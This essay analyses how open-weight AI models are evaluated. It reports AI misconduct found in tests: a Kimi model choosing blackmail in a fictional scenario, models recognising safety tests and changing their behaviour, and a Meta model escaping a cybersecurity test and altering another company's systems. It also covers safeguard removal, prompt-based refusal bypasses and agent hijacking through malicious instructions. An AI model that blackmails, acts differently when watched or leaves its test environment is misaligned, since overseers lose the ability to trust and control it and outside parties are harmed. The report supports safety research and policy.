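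Later releases tended to disclose less. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases, each pair from the same model family. The score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's first three models in the audit each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 3.

A model's score can rise even when its developer still withholds information it published for an earlier model. Meta's report on the first Llama model named the data sources and gave the proportion of training text drawn from each. The score fell from 10 to 6 with Llama 2, then rose to 8 with Llama 3.1 because Meta explained much more about how it had processed the data. But Meta still did not name its sources. A researcher studying which sources Llama 3.1 learned from would find the first Llama model's documentation more helpful, but could not assume that it still applied.

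These results do not show that developers withdrew documents or meant to hide anything. The audit counted information as lost if a developer kept the same data procedures but did not say so in the new report. Older releases have also had more time to accumulate documentation. Some developers measured overlap with a few tests but not all of them, and a zero can leave out this useful partial information.

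Still, when a developer doesn't say whether its data changed, an evaluator has the same problem whether or not it did. Islam and Zaman recommend that each release identify which earlier descriptions still apply and which have changed. This would take very little work, because the developer already knows what changed.

### Tests designed for open weights

Good documentation would help evaluators with any model, but open-weight models also need worst-case testing because developers cannot rely on the models' safeguards after release.

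In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a 2026 paper for the American research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers' evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches and review how developers evaluated 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

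A family could fail all four criteria and still come with dozens of ability and safety scores, because the criteria address what ordinary evaluation leaves out. The count also gives each family the same weight, whether its models are near the frontier or far behind it, so it is better evidence about common practice than about the total risk that developers left unmeasured. It is quite strong evidence about practice, because the review covers many more model families than the transparency index and extends almost a year later.

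Few developers appear to do worst-case testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that testing open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning is uncommon, and cites the RAND review among its evidence.

One obstacle to tampering tests is the amount of computing they take, because an evaluator has to retrain the model, perhaps many times. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that this makes the tests particularly hard to run across the thousands of models that already exist. Evaluators also have no agreed method. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that researchers do not yet know how to estimate a model's worst behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. If a developer trains its model for harm and has little success, the model may be fairly safe, or the attempt may have been weak.

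Outsiders face these difficulties too, usually with less computing power and less knowledge of the model. If the developer skips worst-case testing because it is expensive, there is little reason to expect a university group to do it soon after release.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai and Moonshot took some precautions with two leading open-weight models of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

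Z.ai also worked with Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, to write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets out what a developer should do before publishing a model's weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list outside scrutiny among the main benefits of open weights, since independent researchers can compare a developer's claims with how the model behaves, but they add that such benefits do not determine whether a developer should release a particular model.

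Tse and colleagues want developers to take precautions at a lower level of dangerous ability in open-weight models than in closed ones, because an open-weight developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the model after release. They also call worst-case testing a necessary step before an open release. Although Z.ai has a commercial interest in releasing open-weight models easily, it does not treat their transparency as a reason to test less before release.

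Outsiders need test results to judge whether a developer has followed its framework. Some results for the GLM series come from organisations other than its developer. In October 2026, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on its index of cyber skills. SaferAI, a nonprofit, had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

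SaferAI's result is for GLM-5.2 and may not hold for GLM-5.3. But it means that an attacker who wanted to use GLM-5.2 for tasks like these would not have needed to remove any refusals first.

Moonshot tried to limit its model's hacking ability as well as which requests it would accept. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that removing cyberattack material from training lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This cancelled about a sixth of the gain over its predecessor, which had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than the earlier model.

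Filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data has worked well in biology. The *Singapore Consensus* describes an experiment in which it made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning biological hazards as safeguards added later in training did. Cyber skills may be harder to remove this way. Much of hacking is reading code and finding mistakes in it, and a developer can't filter that out without making the model a worse programmer. The modest fall in Kimi's score fits this explanation, though one test of one model can't confirm it.

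The 81% score also describes the model as Moonshot released it, but anyone with the weights can train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. To learn how much protection the removal gives, an evaluator would have to do this training and measure how quickly the model regained the lost skill. If a few hours of training restored the original score, the removal would deter only the least determined attackers.

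Outsiders could not run that experiment during the 12 days when Moonshot was selling access to the model but had not released the weights. Anyone with an account could have tested the model's hacking skills through the API, but Moonshot had already announced when it would publish the weights, so it would have had to break a public promise to delay them after a bad result. A developer that wants such a period to serve as a safety check could announce beforehand which results would make it postpone the weights, and set the release date only after outsiders have finished testing.

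## Do outsiders examine open-weight models after release?

Outsiders test the best-known open-weight models and often publish results within a few weeks of release. But most of these tests leave the model's trained refusals in place, and developers who respond to the results usually do so in their next model. Less prominent models and the thousands of modified copies get much less attention.

### Evaluations from September 2025 to November 2026

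The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, regularly tests Chinese open-weight models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

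CAISI has also checked developers' claims about what their models can do. In DeepSeek's results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) chose its tests in advance, included some that were not public, and concluded in May that the model was about eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of science questions, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions, so the disagreement seems to come mostly from their choice of tests.

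CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with 7% in English.

For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own cloud servers. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to work as an agent and develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw.

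Government testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were released. Moonshot began selling access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In between, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never prevented an attempt. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests.

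The security testing company Irregular later ran its own copy of K3. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was the first open-weight model the company had tested that solved any challenge in a set of multi-stage attacks. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025. K3 solved none of the harder challenges, which involve finding flaws in real software.

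*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examined behaviour rather than hacking skill, and compared two hosted copies of K3. One ran on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter and the model's step-by-step reasoning on. The other ran the official weights at Together, a cloud provider, with both off. In a fictional scenario that gave it the opportunity, the model used blackmail in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% at Together. Because the filter and the reasoning changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects. The filter's effect on refusals was clearer. Moonshot's service rejected 70% of harmless requests, while the model without the filter refused only 4%. Testing only Moonshot's service would therefore have revealed little about how often the downloaded model refuses.

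After Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model refused nearly all direct requests for help with attacks, but that a simple technique almost completely eliminated those refusals.

| Model | Evaluator | Subject | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | NIST | Ability, security, censorship, cost | About 250 days after the weights |
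| DeepSeek V3.1 | NIST | Ability, security, censorship, cost | About 40 days after |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Ability, censorship | 36 days after |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Ability, security, safeguards | At least 31 days after |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber skills | About five weeks after |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | Cyber skills, safeguards | 4 days before |
| Kimi K3 | Agarwal | Honesty, refusals, persuasion, misconduct, knowledge | 14 days after |
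| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Struppek and colleagues | Safeguards | 5 days after |

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, but it cites a company valuation from 17 July, so it must have come out later.

A month is fast for careful testing, but people can download a popular model many times in that period. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports over 3 million downloads a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% of gpt-oss's downloads in its first month. The number of copies in use after the same testing delay can therefore differ greatly between models.

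### What the tests missed

In these evaluations, even well-funded government testers made little use of what the weights allow, and their published results fall short of worst-case testing. CAISI had GLM-5.2 on its own servers but did not test any version with the trained refusals removed. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompting. AISI made no special effort to bring out the full cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and thinks its results slightly understate what the models can do.

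They had practical reasons for this. An ordinary test lets CAISI compare many models in the same way, and removing refusals would have changed little on tasks GLM-5.2 never refused. But developers cannot count on outsiders to do worst-case testing for them.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In all 100 runs that Agarwal checked by hand, K3 stated that it was in a test, and in 42 it named the type of test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found similar awareness in several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6. Neo Research also found that models changed their behaviour when they noticed a test. Well-known public tests may therefore become less useful as more evaluators run them.

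### What developers did with the results

Moonshot published K3's weights on the promised date, four days after the two governments reported that the model's safeguards did not prevent attempts at hacking. Moonshot could still have changed its plans in that time, but going ahead may have been reasonable, since K3 was well behind the best closed models.

Three months later, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links this to growing fears about AI-powered cyberattacks. The government results may have contributed, but the order of events does not prove it. The change did not affect the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

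Moonshot had not replied to Agarwal's request for a response when the audit came out four days later. The Next Web reported that Z.ai did not answer TechCrunch's questions about SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2. Z.ai later released GLM-5.3 in stages, though it is unclear whether outside testing was the reason.

The evaluations may have had more effect on deployers. A company choosing a model for an email agent could read about R1-0528's vulnerability to hijacking and pick another model without needing DeepSeek's cooperation.

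### Who can do this work

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, by Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), divides the people and organisations involved in AI evaluation into six types: model developers, evaluators, consumers, regulators, funders and the media. The evaluators include academic groups, independent laboratories and auditors, some of whom take money from the companies they assess. In this scheme, regulators cannot see a model's true abilities, so they rely on public scores, audits, incident reports and news. Funders move money towards developers with high scores. Dave and colleagues built the scheme for a simulation, so it describes roles and does not count real evaluators. But it helps explain why a famous model gets tested several times while an obscure one may not get tested at all. Evaluators need readers and funding, and results about obscure models attract little of either.

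Politics can also affect which models get tested. The US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, but it is part of a government that has an interest in the comparison. That interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and anyone with the weights can repeat the public tests.

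Running a test can be cheap. AISI estimates that one attempt at its 32-step attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' list prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. It is harder to build the simulated network, which takes experts, and to interpret the results.

Tests that need the weights cost more. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Just holding them in memory would require 20 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000, and fine-tuning the model would require more. Evaluators can rent processors, but many will instead use a copy hosted by a cloud company, as Agarwal did, and lose much of the access that made the open release useful.

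*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. It distinguishes between deciding what to test and controlling the resources the test requires. In one joint exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and there is no record that the Kenyan researchers ran any models. Across the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but did not control its infrastructure had partial independence at most.

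Publishing the weights removes one obstacle to outside evaluation, since a developer can't take a downloaded model away from an evaluator it dislikes. Evaluators still need processors, money and staff for each new model. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power.

An evaluator of an open-weight model can also depend on a closed one. Agarwal used an OpenAI model to grade K3's answers, including answers about biology. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for prohibited biological use, which interrupted the audit, though the finished results survived.

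### Why most modified versions go untested

Anyone who downloads a model can modify it and publish the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals, so test results for the original may not hold for a modified version.

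Nobody has a complete list of the modified versions of open-weight models. Some are on public sites under unhelpful names, and others are on company servers or private computers. Several people in different countries may each change a model in turn, and any of them could add a backdoor. An evaluator who finds a problem may not be able to tell who introduced it.

Testing all of them would also be expensive. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated attack with each of 1,000 versions of GLM-5.2 would cost about $460,000 at Z.ai's list price. This would measure only one kind of skill, and many of the versions would probably be out of date before the testers finished.

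Evaluators could test only the most downloaded versions and a random sample of the rest, because many copies are nearly identical and most have few users. It would also help to train the original further to see the worst it can do. If a few hours of training can remove its refusals and bring out a dangerous skill, evaluators can assume that some modified versions have that skill without having to find them.

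### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

People who expect outsiders to find flaws in open-weight models are often thinking of open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report mistakes. Two famous cases show how well this works.

Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL, a free program that much of the internet used to encrypt traffic. It let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The flawed version came out in March 2012, and the public learned of the problem in April 2014. Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, each found it independently. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. After Heartbleed, companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook paid into a Linux Foundation programme that funded OpenSSL's developers and an outside audit of its code.

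The other flaw was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of Lasse Collin, the volunteer who maintained the widely used compression tool xz in his spare time. Jia Tan then added a backdoor that could give an attacker control of some Linux computers. The first affected version came out on 24 February 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was not auditing xz, exposed the backdoor 34 days later after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Collin then did much of the follow-up checking himself, going back through the project's earlier changes.

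Public code let outsiders find both Heartbleed and the xz backdoor and prove what caused them. But Heartbleed remained in OpenSSL, one of the most important programs on the internet, for two years, and the discovery of the xz backdoor depended partly on luck. Substantial funding for checking OpenSSL arrived only after the damage. Open-weight models may follow the same pattern, with many people using a model and each assuming that someone else has checked it.

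The comparison also overstates how easily people can find and fix problems in model weights. Freund traced a strange delay to particular code, but an evaluator can rarely trace a model's strange behavior to particular weights. Programmers fixed Heartbleed by adding a few checks to the code, and anyone could read the fix. Correcting a model usually means training it again, which takes processors and suitable data, and can make it worse at something else.

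Software also has many people who can repair it. Outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish an improved version, but very few could retrain one with 2.8 trillion parameters. Outsiders also usually lack the original training data, so most depend on the developer for a thorough correction.

Finally, almost everyone running OpenSSL wanted Heartbleed fixed, but some users of a model want it to be able to write exploits. Publicising this ability warns defenders, but it also shows attackers which model to download.

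### How corrections spread

When a closed model has a flaw, its developer can change the version that everyone uses without asking each user, though developers don't always do this quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one.

An open-weight developer can publish a corrected model and replace the one on its own service. Cloud companies that host the model can switch too, and their customers then get the correction without doing anything. Everyone else has to hear about the problem, download the new weights and check that their product still works. Those who fine-tuned the old model also have to fine-tune the new one, because the correction does not pass automatically to versions made from the original.

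Software users often fail to update even when the fix is small and free. Robert Graham, a security researcher, scanned the internet just after the Heartbleed bug was announced and found about 600,000 vulnerable servers. Two months later, about 300,000 were still vulnerable. Updating a model is usually more work than installing a fix like that, and the new version may write differently or fail at tasks the old one did well. A company that chose open weights to keep its model the same has a particular reason to wait.

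Developers can ask sites such as Hugging Face, where most people get open weights, to remove a flawed version. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that governments could also act through these sites and the large cloud companies, which would put a banned model out of reach of most ordinary users. These measures would slow the spread of a flawed model, but they would not delete copies on private computers or stop people sharing them elsewhere.

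How well a correction works depends on whom the flaw hurts. Outside testing after release helps protect a deployer whose agent can be hijacked, because the deployer has a good reason to switch to a safer version. It does much less to protect the victims of malware written with a model, because the malware's author has no reason to give up the version that helps.

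## Which risks must be measured before the weights are published?

An open-weight developer needs to find the worst dangers before it publishes the weights, because attackers can ignore any correction it makes later. This is the main reason to want more evaluation before an open release than before a closed one.

### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. The developer of a closed model might notice an account asking for help with successive steps of an attack, and suspend it. Tse and colleagues point out that an open-weight developer can't spot such patterns or trace an incident back to a user. The developer also can't make users keep the watermarks that identify AI-generated text, images and video, which makes fakes harder to detect.

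Finally, users can remove the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant ones are only harder to remove. Modified open-weight image models are already the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The largest language models are harder to misuse in this way, because modifying and running them takes skill and expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. But only one of them has to modify the model, and others can then download the result, although they still need to rent the hardware to run it.

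Suppose a dangerous ability does the same amount of harm every month, and outsiders discover it two months after release. If the model is closed, a developer that responds at once limits the harm to two months' worth. If the model is open-weight, the harm continues until people have built defences against it, which could take years. Finding the danger before release therefore prevents more harm if the model is open, even if the two models are equally likely to be dangerous.

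Closed weights can be stolen. In a letter supporting open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) argues that relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe, partly because someone could breach them. A thief would have the model without its safeguards, and the developer could not get the copies back, which is a good reason for closed developers to do some worst-case testing too. But Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, whereas an open-weight developer knows that strangers will get the weights.

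### Testing the most harmful version

Developers used to estimate the dangers of an open release by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) points out that this measures the model as the developer released it, but a determined attacker will use a modified one.

gpt-oss-120b is the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. A version that no longer refused and had extra biology training scored above 20%, OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts. Testing only the released model would have revealed almost nothing about its knowledge of biological threats.

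*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists worst-case tests among its priorities, on the grounds that every country has an interest in managing the misuse of models that spread across borders.

For such a test, the evaluator first has to decide who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recommends that developers specify this in advance using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test of what a beginner could do in a week is weak evidence of what a state laboratory could do in a year. If developers don't specify the attacker, two of them can call their models safe and mean different things.

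Evaluators also need tests written by experts to find out whether a modified model's answers to harmful questions are correct and reasonably complete. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which showed that the refusals were gone, but the answer would only help an attacker if it met both conditions.

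### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train the model to reach the "High" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

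Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had good infrastructure, specialised data and at least $1 million for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training systems to make one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for cybersecurity, and released neither.

They compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below High in both fields. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

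| Biology test | Expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for experts working by consensus | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the baseline |
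| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the baseline |

The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on hands-on knowledge and lower on the other tests. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison. But without the extra training or web access, gpt-oss scored about the same as or lower than at least one existing open-weight model on most of the tests. In four tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the modified gpt-oss scored on average about as well as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

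In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the modified model scored within the margin of error of the original and three points below o3. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. The original had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from a lack of general competence, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early.

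Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network probably couldn't.

The study also gives a reason to test safeguards instead of assuming they work. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. Filtering has worked much better in other experiments, so how a developer filters the data seems to matter.

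The results may still understate the worst case. The training data was small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and the models had only basic tools. Most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes for steps in making a weapon, so they could not directly measure how much the models would help someone make one.

### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details about the training data and earlier results from a modified o4-mini. They could also question the paper's authors for an hour.

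METR (2025) reports that OpenAI would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. METR, which made 17 of the 22, counted eight of its own as implemented and one as partly addressed.

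OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' scores, then tested all the models again. It also added TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online, so a model could not have memorised them.

METR remained concerned about the threshold for High. The older o3 already beat the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA, so OpenAI's decision to class a model as High could depend heavily on that one test. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore don't know what score would have stopped the release of gpt-oss, although they can see its actual scores.

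METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential, asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR removed the reference but says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the results and concluded that the modified versions did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model, although they thought the model might add a small amount of new biological capability.

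The outside reviewers improved the tests, but OpenAI ran most of them, set the threshold and made the release decision. The evaluation was still unusually thorough for an open-weight release, since most of the model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed met none of their criteria.

### What has changed since August 2025

The comparison with o3 is no longer reassuring. In August 2025, OpenAI was already treating another of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. A year earlier, OpenAI had judged its best released models to be well below High in that category. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

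Open-weight models have improved too. No version of gpt-oss completed a simulated network attack unaided, but Kimi K3 completed a different one in July 2026. AISI urges people with access to the most capable closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in cyber skills holds, an open-weight model could match Astra around spring 2027.

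It has also become harder to show that a model is not dangerous. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out, even after extensive testing, that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That month David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

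gpt-oss was an easy case by this standard because it failed at some tasks an attacker would need it to do. Once a model passes every available test, the developer has to judge whether its high scores mean it would help a real attacker.

Outside testers can now get deeper access than the gpt-oss reviewers had, at least to some closed models. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied a variant with no biological safeguards. In SecureBio's tests, an early variant that had its trained refusals but not OpenAI's filters rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every such request. OpenAI released the model 22 days after first giving SecureBio access.

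Outside testing before release can therefore lead a developer to add new refusals within weeks, but this correction works well only in a closed model. Attackers could remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so its developer would have to test what the model could do without safeguards.

### The case against precaution

People who oppose precaution usually start from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described this as a widely accepted way to judge openness. If several models of similar ability are already public, an attacker who can't download a new one will use one of the others. Withholding the new model then prevents little harm, and everyone else loses the use of it.

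On this view, precaution also has drawbacks. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses, researchers and public agencies must rent essential technology from a few companies. With open weights, these users can check a model for hidden faults, adapt it to their own work and keep their data private. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

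Precautions could also make it harder to defend against attacks. Microsoft argues that relying on a small number of closed models would create single points of failure, and that wider testing makes models more secure. Tse and colleagues support precautions, but agree that defenders investigating an attack benefit from running and adapting a model on their own systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that if American rules penalised open-weight models, other countries would take the lead in them.

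AI Frontiers also points out that an attacker needs more than a model. Companies that synthesise DNA can refuse dangerous orders, and security firms can fix vulnerable software. AI Frontiers argues that any restriction should require evidence of serious harm, and judged in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was more cautious, finding too little evidence either to conclude that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or to rule them out in future.

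The argument about competition is a strong one against bans and licences, but testing a model restricts nobody. AI Frontiers itself would accept a requirement for third-party evaluation before release "if necessary", with the results going to government testers. People who want good evidence before any restriction should welcome worst-case tests, since these are one of the best ways to get it. The cost of these tests is a fairer objection, because OpenAI could easily pay for a study like the one on gpt-oss, but a small company or university might not be able to.

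The argument about defence is harder to settle. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while defenders have to protect everything, and that early polling of experts suggests AI may favour attackers in the short term. AI Frontiers' view that models give attackers little help predates Astra by a year, so it needs fresh evidence, at least for cyberattacks.

### Small increases and moving baselines

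Even if each release adds little risk, many releases together can add a lot. Suppose experts consider a score of 60 on some test dangerous, and the best open-weight model scores 45. Five developers then release models one after another, each scoring three points higher than the last. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the fifth model scores 60. Wallace and colleagues warn of this, and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

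Marginal risk can also shrink while the model stays the same, as happened during the gpt-oss study. When SecureBio ran its tests, the modified gpt-oss was generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model available for comparison. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI ran further tests and found that they were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. This reasoning was reasonable for one company's decision, but if every developer uses it, each release makes the next one easier to justify. A developer with a worrying result can also wait for a competitor to release first.

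The choice of baseline also matters. For biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with an unreleased version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper estimate of what attackers could get by tricking the public version. The lower score of gpt-oss was good evidence that it was below the High threshold, but weaker evidence that it added nothing to what attackers already had. Even an open-weight model of equal ability can add risk, because the developer of a closed model can monitor its users and withdraw the model.

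The comparison with other open-weight models had the opposite bias. Wallace and colleagues did not train those models for harm or give them the same tools, so any lead the modified gpt-oss had over them probably overstates the marginal risk.

A developer could avoid some of these problems by comparing its model with what was available on a fixed date, and by setting an absolute limit that stays the same whatever competitors release.

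### Is testing pointless if attackers can remove the safeguards?

Some people object that safety reviews of open-weight models are pointless because attackers will remove whatever safeguards the reviewers approve. MacCarthy replies that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. But the two cases are less similar than this implies, because the developer of a closed model can still shut down an attacker's account.

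The objection applies to tests of safeguards, not to tests of ability. Removing a model's refusals makes its existing knowledge easier to reach but doesn't add any. Attackers can add some knowledge through further training, and a worst-case test measures how much this helps them. If the result is bad, the developer can retrain the model without the dangerous material, release a weaker model, give defenders time to prepare, or keep the weights private.

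Safeguards are also worth testing for the sake of ordinary users, who have no reason to remove them. A model that goes beyond its instructions can do damage even when a well-meaning user has left every safeguard in place. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test, because of a testing company's mistake, and had altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that it would make no sense to test that version less thoroughly because of this plan.

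### Which risks can wait

Scrutiny after release can reduce a risk if the model's users want the problem fixed and the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. Unreliable answers usually meet both conditions. A company whose tool gives false information will lose customers, so it has a reason to check the answers or switch models. A model's dangerous knowledge meets neither condition, because the people who would misuse it want the model to keep it, and a single successful attempt could be catastrophic.

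| Risk | What people can do after release | Evaluation needed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or unreliable answers | Test the model on their own tasks, check its answers or switch models | Ordinary tests with published results |
| Bias or poor performance in some languages | Measure the problem and train a better version | Ordinary tests with published results |
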